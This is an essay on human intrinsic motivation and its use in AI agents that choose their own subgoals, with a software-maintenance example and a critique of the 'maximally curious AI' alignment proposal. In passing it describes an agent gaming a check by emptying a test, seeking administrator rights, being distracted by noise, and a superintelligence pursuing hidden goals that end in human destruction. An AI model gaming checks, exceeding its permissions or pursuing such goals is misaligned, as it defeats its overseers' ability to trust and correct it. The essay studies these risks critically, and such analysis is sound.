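# Human intrinsic motivation as a guide for AI agents that set their own subgoals

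## What it means for an agent to choose its own goals

Intrinsic motivation is the tendency to do something for its own sake. Infants show it when they grasp, throw, bite and squash new objects within reach, and adults show it when they do crosswords or garden. Psychologists began to study it closely around 1950, first in monkeys and rats and later in people. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have built versions of the idea into artificial agents, which are programs or robots that act in an environment and learn from what happens. Some of these agents now generate their own goals.

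An agent that sets its own goals needs some standard for setting them well. Human intrinsic motivation is an obvious candidate, because people choose many of their goals without anyone rewarding them and learn a great deal that way. But three questions about an idea such as curiosity are easily confused: whether it describes how people choose goals, whether building it into a machine helps the machine learn, and whether it would lead the machine to choose goals that people want pursued. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the other two.

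### Doing something for its own sake

Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, call an activity intrinsically motivated when people do it for its inherent interest and enjoyment, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for any other reason. Extrinsic motivation therefore covers both a pupil who works under threat and one who has come to endorse the value of the work, a change that psychologists call internalisation.

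Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, use the example of a child's homework to distinguish intrinsic motivation from internal motivation. A child who does homework to avoid punishment is extrinsically motivated. So is a child who does it out of a conviction that it will lead to a dream job, because the homework is still a means to something else, even though the conviction comes from inside the child. A child is intrinsically motivated only when they enjoy a maths problem the way others enjoy a video game. In another example, a child who loves tennis but dislikes cycling cycles to the court without being told to. The child chose to cycle, but only as a way to get to tennis. Choosing a goal for oneself is therefore different from pursuing it for its own sake, and much of the trouble with machines comes from treating the two as the same.

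Early research on intrinsic motivation grew out of the failure of Clark Hull's drive theory to explain some animal behaviour. The theory, dominant in the 1940s, explained all behaviour as an effort to reduce bodily deficits such as hunger or pain. *On what motivates us* (Morris, Grehl and colleagues, 2022) describes two results that did not fit: hungry rats put up with painful electric shocks to explore a new place, and Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles with no prize on offer. Harlow coined the term "intrinsic motivation" for the monkeys' behaviour. Monkeys he rewarded for playing explored the puzzles less on their own than monkeys he had not rewarded, according to *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* (Di Domenico and Ryan, 2017).

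Some psychologists tried to fix drive theory by adding a drive to explore or to manipulate. Robert White objected in 1959 that exploration does not work like hunger, because nothing ends it as a meal ends hunger, and animals often act to increase it. He proposed a general urge to have effects on the world, "effectance", which he thought nerves and muscles tend towards when hunger or another strong need is not occupying them. Daniel Berlyne, who worked on curiosity in the same years, distinguished the attraction of new sights and sounds from the desire for knowledge, and the wish for one particular fact from the restlessness of boredom (Kidd and Hayden, 2015, *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*). He traced exploration to properties such as novelty, surprise and complexity, which depend on comparing one piece of information with another.

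Edward Deci and Richard Ryan drew on White's work to develop self-determination theory, now the main framework in the field. In this theory, intrinsic motivation rests on psychological needs for competence (a feeling of mastery) and autonomy (a sense that one's actions are one's own). The third basic need is relatedness, the sense of belonging. Deci's early experiments found that tangible rewards can reduce people's interest in an activity they already enjoyed, as Harlow had seen in monkeys. Psychologists still argue over how general this effect is, and Morris and colleagues also cite studies in which the prospect of a reward raised intrinsic motivation.

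An observer often cannot tell which kind of motivation drives a behaviour. A monkey that performs a colour task to earn a look outside its box may be curious, or, as Kidd and Hayden point out, may expect the view to contain something useful. Engineers, by contrast, can read the reward they wrote for an agent. For a machine, an intrinsic reward is a number that the agent computes from its own learning or experience and tries to increase. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires the agent to compute it only from what it observes in its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment.

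Oudeyer and Kaplan add a stricter condition, which they take from Berlyne: the calculation must not depend on what the signals mean. A drive towards surprising situations meets this condition, whatever the situations are, but a drive towards food or water does not, because it depends on knowing which signal stands for food or water. The condition lets engineers use the same formula for a maze and a robot arm. It also seriously limits the formula as a guide to good goals, because the calculation cannot distinguish discovery from damage when both are surprising.

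### Conditions, checks and the reasons behind them

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a machine's goal as a compact description of the condition to bring about, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot arm, the description might be a set of target coordinates for a block, and the function might return 1 when the block is within a small distance of them and 0 otherwise. The description can also be a sentence, such as "put the cylinder in the drawer", with a trained classifier to judge whether the scene satisfies it.

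Suppose an operator tells an agent to keep a software library reliable, and the agent has spare hours after finishing the urgent work. It could repair an unstable test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. It could learn to use a profiling tool, which measures where a program spends its time, or rewrite the parser, which turns raw text into structured data. It could also watch the random noise in the system's logs or acquire administrator rights over the machines the library runs on. Google already offers a more limited agent of this kind. *Enable suggested tasks to let Jules find issues proactively* (2025) announces a feature that lets Google's coding agent Jules scan a repository for the "to do" notes programmers leave in their code, draft a plan for each and present it for approval.

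A person has asked the maintenance agent for reliability, so that is its assigned goal. Repairing the test is a subgoal, a goal the agent sets itself as a step towards another. The subgoal's condition might be that the test gives the same result whenever the code is the same, and its check might be two hundred runs without a failure. An agent that deletes the test's contents would pass the check without meeting the condition.

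A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a step to anything else. If an agent maintaining a software library learns to use a profiler to find the slow code behind a run of timeouts, learning the profiler is a subgoal. A second agent that would go on learning profilers whether or not the library ever benefited has a final goal that nobody assigned, though the two agents might type the same commands for an afternoon.

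*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of autonomy in machines. At the lowest level, someone else sets the goal and the system works out how to reach it. At the middle level, the final task is still fixed, but the system breaks it down by setting its own subgoals and building skills it can later combine. The highest level is open-ended learning, in which the system keeps acquiring knowledge and skills for as long as it runs, without a particular task. The maintenance agent is at the middle level, but it would move to the highest if it were instructed to keep learning anything it could about software.

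Van Lier and colleagues describe the robot as having a top-level "meta-task", to learn as much as possible, which somebody gave it. They grant that autonomy can extend to setting final goals, but they count that as human or full autonomy and set it aside. They also regard open-ended learning as remote from most applied robotics, where developers build machines for a specific purpose, though they expect its techniques to help when a task is underspecified or the surroundings keep changing. "Keep the library reliable" is an example of a very underspecified task.

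### The loop of an autotelic agent

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns a situation into an action, to collect more reward. The ordinary version has one reward function for one task. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning gives the policy a second input, the goal, and makes the reward depend on that goal too. A single network can then move a block left or right depending on the goal, and practice at moving it to one position helps with nearby positions. Engineers usually still supply the list of goals.

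An autotelic agent supplies them itself. The word joins the Greek for "self" and "goal". Psychologists apply it to activities that people do for their own sake, whereas Colas and colleagues apply it to agents that represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals. Their general algorithm runs as a loop:

1. The agent represents goals. It holds a goal space, the set of goals it can describe to itself, with a scoring function that applies to any of them.
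2. It observes its starting situation and picks a goal with a selection rule.
3. It acts, running its policy with that goal as input, and stores each situation, action and result in memory.
4. It scores the stored attempts with its own scoring function. It can also rescore a failure as a success at something else: an arm that missed the left-hand target but pushed the block to the right has produced a good example of pushing right.
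5. It updates its policy from these scores. It may also revise its goal space, its scoring function and its selection rule, and then it starts again.

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if engineers wrote the goal space and the scoring function by hand. They are willing to include Agent57, a game-playing system that chooses how heavily to weigh intrinsic against extrinsic reward before each episode, provided the selection mechanism counts as part of the agent. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes agents with much more control over their goals. These agents are built on language models and write whole tasks for themselves in ordinary sentences, with no intrinsic reward attached to individual actions. They can represent nearly any goal that a person can put into words, including gaining administrator rights.

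### Three roles for an intrinsic signal

An intrinsic signal such as novelty or surprise could serve in this loop as an aid to learning, a rule for choosing among permitted subgoals, or the agent's final goal. Because the same formula can fill all three roles, people easily apply conclusions about one role to another.

As an aid to learning, the signal is a bonus that designers add to the task reward during training so that the agent explores when task reward is rare. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) formalizes this using the "optimal reward problem" of Singh and colleagues, which is to find the intrinsic reward that, when used to train an agent, leads it to collect the most task reward over its lifetime, across a range of tasks. Under this definition, a bonus is valuable only for its effect on task reward, and one that lowers task reward is a bad bonus.

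When used as a selection rule, the signal ranks subgoals that someone has already allowed. The best-known candidate for this signal is learning progress, the rate at which performance on an activity is changing. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues) describes it as a way to pick goals of intermediate difficulty. The maintenance agent's operator might permit the test, the profiler and the parser, and let the signal determine their order.

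An intrinsic reward signal is an agent's final goal when the agent works for nothing else. Running the agent without a task reward is not enough, because researchers often let an agent explore freely first and then train it on tasks the researchers chose. In that case, the free exploration was an aid to learning.

Experiments on the first of these roles compare the task reward earned by agents with and without the bonus. A good result shows that the bonus helped the agent gain experience useful for a task that someone else chose. Having a task reward also corrects much of the error that a bonus can introduce. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes how a bonus can mislead an agent. An agent rewarded for encountering situations it cannot predict may keep watching a television that changes channels at random, while one rewarded for accurate predictions may stare at a blank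 wall. The paper defines the value of information as how much the information raises the best expected return the agent can achieve. By that measure, hours of random television are worth nothing, however high the prediction error, and the same is true of the log noise in the maintenance example.

Researchers have found ways to stop such a bonus from displacing the real reward. Lidayan and colleagues rate the agent's whole history of experience h with a number φ(h), called a potential, and add a bonus of γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁) at each step, where γ is a factor a little below one that makes later rewards count for less. When the discounted bonuses are summed over n steps, the middle terms cancel, leaving γⁿφ(hₙ) − φ(h₀). If φ is bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, and the second doesn't depend on how the agent behaved. They prove that when the potential is bounded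 and only ever rises, no learning algorithm can settle on behaviour that maximises the combined reward to the detriment of the real one.

A bonus of this form therefore steers early exploration but later stops affecting which behaviour is best. If it were the agent's only aim, it would rank no course of action above any other over a long enough run, so it can help the agent learn but is useless as a final goal. Other bonuses continue to affect which behaviour is best, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes agents that optimise the intrinsic reward at the expense of the task.

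Going from a learning aid to a rule for selecting subgoals is a shorter step, but it still needs its own evidence. During training, a wasted attempt usually uses up some computing time, and the experimenter then resets the environment, whereas the maintenance agent practises on a library that people use. Rewriting the parser might teach the agent more than any other available project and still be a poor use of the week, because the old parser worked. A signal that ranks the permitted subgoals also doesn't help determine which ones to permit. Administrator rights might speed up both the agent's learning and its repairs, but the operator could still have good reason to refuse them. *From Language to Drives* (2026) says it remains largely unresolved how to fit human purposes into a system that learns in this open-ended way.

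The experiments give hardly any support for using intrinsic motivation as a final goal, because there is no agreed measure of success once the task is removed. Colas and colleagues treat performance on later tasks only as a proxy, and conclude that people will have to judge open-ended agents subjectively, by whether they find the agents' behaviour interesting. They also note that human curiosity emerged from an evolutionary process that favours reproductive success. A machine that copied it perfectly would have a drive shaped by that process, which is not what the users of a software library need.

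## Novelty and surprise, and the proposal of a maximally curious AI

Engineers building a curious agent usually start with one of two signals. Novelty measures how unfamiliar a situation is to the agent. Surprise measures how far an outcome departs from the agent's prediction. As formulas, the two can rank the same pair of situations in opposite orders, although the words are near synonyms in ordinary speech.

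### Counting visits and measuring errors

The simplest novelty bonus is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where uncertainty about an average of n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

A visit counter is little use to an agent that sees through a camera, because no two images match exactly and each would count as a first visit. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) reviews the usual substitutes for counting. Some methods store past situations and score a new one by its distance from the nearest stored one. Random network distillation (RND) freezes one neural network at random settings and trains a second to copy its outputs. The second network's error is low on images like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones,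 so the error works as a rough inverse count.

On all these measures, novelty depends on the learner's history as well as on the object. Twomey and Westermann (2017), in *Curiosity‐based learning in infants*, illustrate this with two babies at a nursery. One has blocks at home and the other has a rattle, so each finds the other's toy more novel.

Surprise requires a model that predicts what will happen next. For images, engineers usually measure surprise as the squared difference between the predicted observation and the real one. When the model assigns probabilities, they can measure it in bits as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. An event given a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, one given 1/8 has 3 bits, and one given 99% has about 0.014 bits.

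Suppose the agent maintaining the software library has never run a certain command but has read in the documentation that it prints the version number, 4.2. Running it would earn the full novelty bonus of 1 but almost no surprise. Suppose also that the unstable test has passed 5,000 times and failed 5,000 times, in an order the agent can't predict. Another failure would earn a novelty bonus of about 0.014 but one bit of surprise. An agent that seeks novelty would therefore run the command, while one that seeks surprise would run the test again.

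People also treat novelty and surprise differently. *Novelty is not surprise* describes a task in which participants made a sequence of choices to find a hidden rewarding state. They tended to head for states they had seldom visited, and a model that seeks novelty explained their choices better than models that explore at random or seek surprise or uncertainty. A novelty-seeker will take a step with a known result if it leads to a rarely visited state. The paper adds that seeking uncertainty might suit people better if they were asked to map the environment as accurately as possible, so the best signal depends on the task.

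### Infants prefer the middle of the range

Both formulas give the most reward to an extreme, either the least familiar situation or the least expected event. Infants' attention doesn't seem to work this way. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animations in which a patterned box rose and fell in front of a toy. The toy was always there on the first reveal. After that, it appeared with a probability that was fixed within each animation and ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 across the 42 animations. An eye-tracker ended each animation once the infant had looked away for one second.

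The researchers used a simple statistical model to measure how predictable each reveal was. The model starts with both outcomes equally likely and updates their probabilities after each event. If a toy has appeared ten times out of ten, the estimated probability of an eleventh appearance is 11/12. Another appearance would carry about 0.13 bits of information, and an empty box about 3.6 bits. Infants were most likely to look away when an event was highly predictable or highly surprising, and most likely to keep watching at around 1.25 bits, a probability of roughly 0.42.

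The effect in this experiment was small. Kidd and colleagues measured distance from the average complexity in standard deviations and squared it, and each extra unit raised the chance of looking away by about 5% (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes that each hid a different object, the rise was 31%, or 43% when the statistical learner also tracked which object tended to follow which. Neither analysis modelled differences between individual infants. The researchers say that other influences, such as an attraction to faces, can easily override the preference.

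*Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites findings that children, like infants, are least likely to turn away from information of medium complexity, and that adults favour images of medium complexity. But Twomey and Westermann cite one study in which newborns learned only from highly predictable sequences, and another in which ten-month-olds learned a category best when each picture differed as much as possible from the last. According to *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, infants also stare at and learn from toys that appear to defy gravity. There is decent evidence that people prefer medium complexity, but what counts as medium depends on how researchers measure complexity.

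Kidd and colleagues suggest that very unlikely events may be a sign that a sequence is unlearnable, or would take too much effort to remember. Twomey and Westermann offer a more mechanical explanation. In their neural network, which learns to reproduce the pictures it receives, the amount of learning is proportional to (i − o) × o(1 − o), where i is the input and o is the network's attempt to reproduce it. The first factor is the mismatch, and the second is how readily the network can change, which is greatest when o is 0.5. For an input of 1, the product becomes o(1 − o)², which peaks at o = 1/3 and falls to zero at o = 0 and o = 1. The network therefore learns almost nothing from a complete mismatch. When it used this product to choose its own pictures, it learned more than under three other rules. This result comes from a simulation, but it gives a concrete reason why a learner might do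 better to avoid the greatest available surprise.

### The noisy television

A well-known weakness of agents that seek the greatest available surprise is that they can get stuck watching something random. Suppose such an agent is in a maze with a television that switches at random among twelve channels. At first it can predict neither the maze nor the television, so both give it plenty of reward. As it explores, its model of the corridors improves and the reward from them falls towards zero. But it can never learn to predict the next channel. Even the best possible model gives each channel a probability of 1/12, so every switch carries log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of surprise, however many switches the agent has seen. One switch now gives as much reward as about 250 steps along a corridor that the agent predicts with 99% confidence, so the agent learns to stay in front of the television.

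The noisy-TV problem arises because prediction error combines two kinds of uncertainty: epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's own ignorance and shrinks with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the agent collects. Hou and colleagues also distinguish noise that is already present, such as a screen that is on, from noise the agent triggers itself, as when it holds the remote control. Noise the agent triggers is often harder to deal with, because the agent can produce as much of it as it chooses.

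Novelty bonuses are vulnerable too, but how vulnerable depends on what the agent counts as the same situation. If it counts channels, after 1,200 switches it has seen each one about a hundred times and earns only 0.1 for another look. If the screen shows static and the agent counts exact images, every image is new and the agent keeps earning the full bonus indefinitely.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested this in a maze with four rooms. In one room, the agent's observations included a number from 0 to 11 that changed randomly at every step. An agent using RND spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained with SGCRL, a goal-conditioned method. Yet the noise lowered the RND agent's success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the SGCRL agent, so an agent in a small maze can spend a lot of time distracted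 and still usually reach its goal.

The noisy television distracts people too. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a version for people in which 61 images stood for places and three disks under each image stood for moves. Six images formed a path to the goals, two were traps, and fifty made up a random region, where one disk led back to the path and the other two led to another of the fifty images, chosen at random. The researchers told participants that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but set the odds so that each person would in practice find only one. They analysed the choices of 57 people over five rounds.

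Participants whose goal was worth 2 francs had reason to hope for something better and kept exploring, and their searches showed no sign of getting shorter between the second round and the fifth. Some of those who had already found the 4-franc goal still wandered into the random region, where they had nothing to gain. Being lost doesn't fully explain this, since 30 of the 57, when asked afterwards to draw a map, correctly drew the whole route from the traps to the last image before the goal. An agent that seeks information would eventually have lost interest in the random region, but the participants did not, and a model that seeks novelty reproduced their behaviour well.

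The two findings are compatible, because the infants who turned away from improbable events had been watching two or three outcomes repeat, whereas these participants had fifty images to get through and were thinking about money. Novelty is also only one possible influence on such choices, and *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* models it separately from learning progress. The participants' distraction is awkward for anyone who hopes to use human curiosity as a standard for machines, because an engineer who copied that curiosity faithfully would copy the distraction too.

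### Repairs, and what they leave unsolved

Researchers have tried several ways to make curious agents ignore noise. Hou and colleagues compared some of these methods on a simulated car that has to explore combinations of position and speed. They divided these combinations into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

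| What earns the reward | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, counting only features the agent's actions affect | 91% | 13% | Noise that the agent sets off itself can still get through |
| Disagreement among several predictive models | 91% | 61% | Training several models costs much more computing time |
| RND copying error | 46% | 28% | Random observations go on looking unfamiliar |
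| Prediction error minus an estimate of the noise | 33% | 13% | The agent needs a lot of data before the estimate is any good |
| Distance from remembered situations | 82% | 54% | Random observations lie far from everything in memory |

Disagreement works because models that have seen enough static all learn to predict its average, so they stop disagreeing even though they are all still wrong. Hou and colleagues' method, which rewards learning progress, lost the least to the noise, falling from 77% to 67%. But three other methods in the table explored more when there was no noise, and with only five runs per method, its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is within the spread of the results. In Atari games, noise sometimes reduced scores to nothing. One method that had scored best on ordinary Space Invaders scored nothing once idling produced random pictures.

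A more principled fix is to reward information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. An agent that has learned that the channels are random gains no information by switching again, so in theory the problem disappears. But the agent has to keep track of many possible models of the world and how likely each is, which Hou and colleagues think takes too much computation for agents that learn from video.

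Belikov doubts that any change to the agent's reward will be enough, and looks to the environment instead. He points out that even people addicted to video games eventually have to stop and eat. He suggests giving artificial agents a limited supply of energy, which every action uses up and which they can restore only in certain places. An agent low on energy would lose some of its actions or move erratically. He develops this proposal for agents that seek control over outcomes, which would avoid erratic movement. An agent that seeks surprise might seek it out, since its own movements would then be harder to predict. A limit on energy also interrupts a pointless activity without giving the agent a better one.

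Even a perfect repair would tell an agent only whether it can learn something, not whether it is worth learning. The logs in the maintenance example show both problems. Suppose every line contains a random identifier of sixteen hexadecimal digits. At 4 bits per digit, each line carries at least 64 bits of surprise, compared with about one bit for a run of the unstable test. An agent that seeks surprise would read the logs all week, and an agent that counts how often it has seen each exact line would do the same, because no line ever repeats.

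The engineers could strip out the identifiers and count types of line instead. A routine message the agent has seen a million times would then earn a bonus of 0.001, and an out-of-memory error it has seen twice would earn 0.71. These bonuses are quite a good guide to where a maintainer should look, but only because the engineers decided that kinds of error matter and identifiers don't. The same counter would also give the agent the full bonus the first time it wiped the test database. An agent rewarded only for what it can learn might still spend the week working out how traffic varies by day of the week, which is learnable but may have nothing to do with reliability.

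### Curiosity as an AI's whole purpose

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as the main safeguard for AI systems far more intelligent than people. He set out the idea in July 2023, while introducing his company xAI, in remarks that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). A "maximally curious" AI, Musk said, would be on humanity's side because humanity is much more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. The argument needs three premises, though Musk states only the first two:

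1. A maximally curious AI seeks out whatever is most interesting.
2. Humanity is more interesting than its absence.
3. An AI that finds something interesting will preserve it.

If all three hold, a maximally curious AI would preserve humanity. Curiosity is this AI's final goal, so it has no assigned goal to correct mistakes that curiosity leads to. When engineers use curiosity only to help an agent learn, a task reward can correct such mistakes.

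Musk still held this view in October 2026, when his biographer Walter Isaacson interviewed him for the podcast *The Builders*. Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, confirms the interview but covers other parts of it. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a condensed Chinese translation on the technology site Huxiu, includes the passage on curiosity. In it, Musk says that the most important principle for making AI safe is the pursuit of truth, together with curiosity about the universe. He argues that a curious system would see human civilisation as a valuable specimen, because a humanity living on several planets contains far more information than a dead universe. The condensed translation is poor evidence for his exact words, but it leaves little doubt about his position.

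In the same interview, Musk argued separately that nobody should force an AI to lie. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it resolves the conflict by killing them. This is a reason to make an AI honest, but an AI can be honest without having discovery as its purpose.

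### Would an interested AI keep people safe?

Comparing humanity only with its absence is too narrow, because an AI powerful enough for the argument to matter could do many other things with the Earth. Alexander asks whether people are more interesting than intelligent lizards, and whether people still would be after the AI had studied them for a thousand years. He also suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would be best satisfied by something people would find very dull. For example, if the definition is based on complexity, random noise may score higher than humanity.

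The formula for surprise supports his point. If surprise were the measure of interest, a page of random letters would be more than four times as interesting as a page of a novel. Claude Shannon estimated that each letter of English text carries only about one bit, because someone who knows the language well can guess much of what comes next. A letter chosen at random from the alphabet carries 4.7 bits.

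A defender of Musk can answer that nobody would use such a crude formula. An AI that valued only what it could learn would soon lose interest in gibberish, and human societies are among the richest learnable things known. This solves the problem of noise, but it doesn't ensure that the AI would care about the parts of human life that people care about. Alexander imagines that the most complex thing about people turns out to be how their fingerprints form, while their food culture follows from a few simple facts about taste. A curious AI might then grow trillions of fingers and feed everyone sludge.

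The unstated premise that an AI will preserve what interests it is even more doubtful. Alexander notes that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely ends well for the flies. An AI might find suffering as informative as happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. In the October interview, Musk said he expects a superintelligence to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, leaving them alone inside a boundary. But humans set up such reserves largely because some of them care about chimpanzees, and curiosity about chimpanzees has also led humans to keep them in laboratories.

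Interest can also run out. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, and returned to less pleasant experiments once they found out. A novelty bonus behaves the same way, since 1/√N falls towards zero as N grows. One reply is that people, unlike rats, keep inventing things, so an observer would never finish studying them. Musk seems to have something like this in mind. When Isaacson asked whether staying rich in information was a survival strategy, Musk agreed, and added that if the universe is a simulation, whoever runs it would shut down dull simulations first. But human survival would then depend on being entertaining, and a peaceful society that changed little from one century to the next because its members were content would be in danger.

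Alexander also predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the physical people as an inconvenience, and run simulations of them. Most of the simulations would be crude, with only enough detail to answer the AI's questions, much as the citizens in the game *SimCity* are little more than sets of preferences about traffic. Similarly, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in "More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book", part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths.

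One objection is that a simulation is only as good as the data behind it, so a careful investigator, unsure which facts might matter later, would not destroy the only civilisation it knew of. I think this is the best argument for expecting a curious AI to spare people, but it supports keeping only a sample. It gives the AI no reason to keep eight billion people, or to let any of them live as they choose.

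### Would training produce a curious AI at all?

All of this assumes that engineers could build an AI with curiosity as its final goal, which Alexander doubts. Suppose they reward an AI whenever it acts curiously, and it goes on to uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune. It has passed every test, but its goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve that goal most easily by emptying the solar system. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate what it is trying to understand. The same training could produce any of these goals, since they all lead to the same behaviour until the AI has the power to act on them.

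Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to truth-seeking, arguing that training an AI to behave as if it cares about truth does not make it robustly care. Their example is Grok, xAI's chatbot. After xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk described it as "too eager to please and be manipulated". The episode is good evidence that a written instruction can have unintended effects, but weaker evidence about training, because the behavior followed a change to Grok's instructions.

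Alexander grants that the problem affects every proposed goal, including kindness. But he thinks curiosity is a particularly bad goal to get slightly wrong, because similar goals include dissecting people to see how they work. A maximally curious AI is also harder to test, because it has little use in an office. An AI that follows orders is useful there now, so its makers will discover many of its faults while it is still weak.

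### Whose morality?

Musk's best reply, from the 2023 remarks, is that "if you try to program morality, you have to ask whose morality". Any list of values favours the people who wrote it, and an AI powerful enough to enforce the list might make their mistakes permanent. Alexander also finds it disturbing that companies give AI systems the values of one time and place, and he worries that this could end moral progress. Curiosity seems to avoid the problem because making an AI curious doesn't require taking a side in moral disputes.

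I doubt that making an AI maximally curious avoids the question of whose interests it should share. A formula such as −log₂ p is neutral because it ignores what signals mean, and for the same reason it gives static a higher score than people. To rank people above static, and living people above a trillion fingers in vats, the designers have to say which kinds of discovery matter. Human curiosity can't settle this, since one child wants to know everything about dinosaurs and another finds them dull. So the designers would still have to answer the question Musk hoped to avoid. Musk doesn't rely on curiosity alone. In another interview, which Cockatoo transcribes, he says that people should try to make sure AI has good values and cares about humanity. If they succeeded, that care would protect people whether or not the AI found them interesting.

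Musk's second worry about programming morality is that an AI trained to be good may flip and become the opposite. People who work on AI call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Alexander sees little evidence for it outside contrived examples. He also points out that curiosity would be no safer, because a curious AI could flip too and would then prefer the Moon to anywhere with people.

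Alexander also argues that an obedient AI is easier to correct than a maximally curious one. If Musk builds an AI that follows his orders, he can order it to be as curious as possible, then tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. If he makes it maximally curious from the start, he can't reverse that decision. Obedience is also dangerous, since the outcome depends on who gives the orders. But the argument is persuasive for an agent that maintains a software library. An operator can let the agent follow its curiosity when there is little work to do and call it back when the library breaks, but only if curiosity is not its final goal.

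By December 2026 Musk had also suggested, in an interview for *Tablet* magazine, that an AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole (translated in a second, similarly titled Huxiu article, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈*, 2026). Unlike maximal curiosity, this goal refers to people, and an AI that kept them in tanks would fail at it.

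## Learning progress as a rule for choosing goals

An agent that seeks learning progress earns reward only while its prediction error is falling. Unlike an agent that seeks surprise, it soon has no reason to watch a television that shows random images. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this kind of reward in 1991. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) later restated the idea in terms of data compression: data is interesting to an observer for as long as the observer keeps finding better ways to compress it.

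### Measuring progress

For an agent choosing among goals, learning progress on a goal g is

LP(g) = C_new(g) − C_old(g)

where C_new(g) is the share of its latest attempts at g that succeeded, and C_old(g) is the share in an equally long run of attempts just before. Ideally the agent would know how much the next stretch of practice will improve its success. Nobody can measure that in advance, so most methods use past progress as a stand-in, as Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, explain. There is some theoretical support for doing so. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, studied how much further a computer can compress a string of data when it gets more running time. They proved that the chance of another breakthrough shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one, and found the same trend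 in three simple computing systems.

The formula above measures progress in competence. Progress in prediction compares two probabilities for the same observation s. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, write it as

log p_after(s) − log p_before(s)

where p_before is the probability the agent's model gave to s before learning from it, and p_after is the probability it gives afterwards. With logarithms to base 2, a model that goes from 1/8 to 1/2 has made 2 bits of progress. For the random television the two probabilities are the same, so progress is zero.

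Colas and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based drives, which concern prediction, from competence-based drives, which concern control. The two can lead an agent to choose different goals. The agent that maintains the software library might get steadily better at predicting when an unstable test will fail without getting any better at repairing it.

Engineers also have to decide what to do when success falls. Signed progress counts a fall from 90% to 70% as −0.2, and a selection rule can treat negative scores as zero. Absolute progress counts the same fall as 0.2. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes the resulting rule, which puts the tasks with the largest improvements or deteriorations first. This rule includes deteriorations because a fall may mean the agent is forgetting something and should practise it again.

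### Four activities for the maintenance agent

Suppose the maintenance agent has made 200 attempts at each of four activities, and compares the latest 100 with the 100 before.

| Activity | Earlier success | Latest success | Progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing formatting errors (mastered) | 98% | 99% | 0.01 | 7.5% |
| Repairing unstable tests (learnable) | 30% | 55% | 0.25 | 67.5% |
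| Reproducing crashes that depend on data it can't see (impossible, apart from flukes) | 5% | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| Guessing whether a random identifier ends in an odd or even digit (noise) | 47% | 53% | 0.06 | 20% |

The last column uses the selection rule from MAGELLAN, a system for language-model agents. The agent makes a fraction ε of its choices at random and the rest in proportion to absolute progress, so with n goals the probability of choosing g is

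P(g) = ε/n + (1 − ε) × |LP(g)| / (sum of |LP| over all goals)

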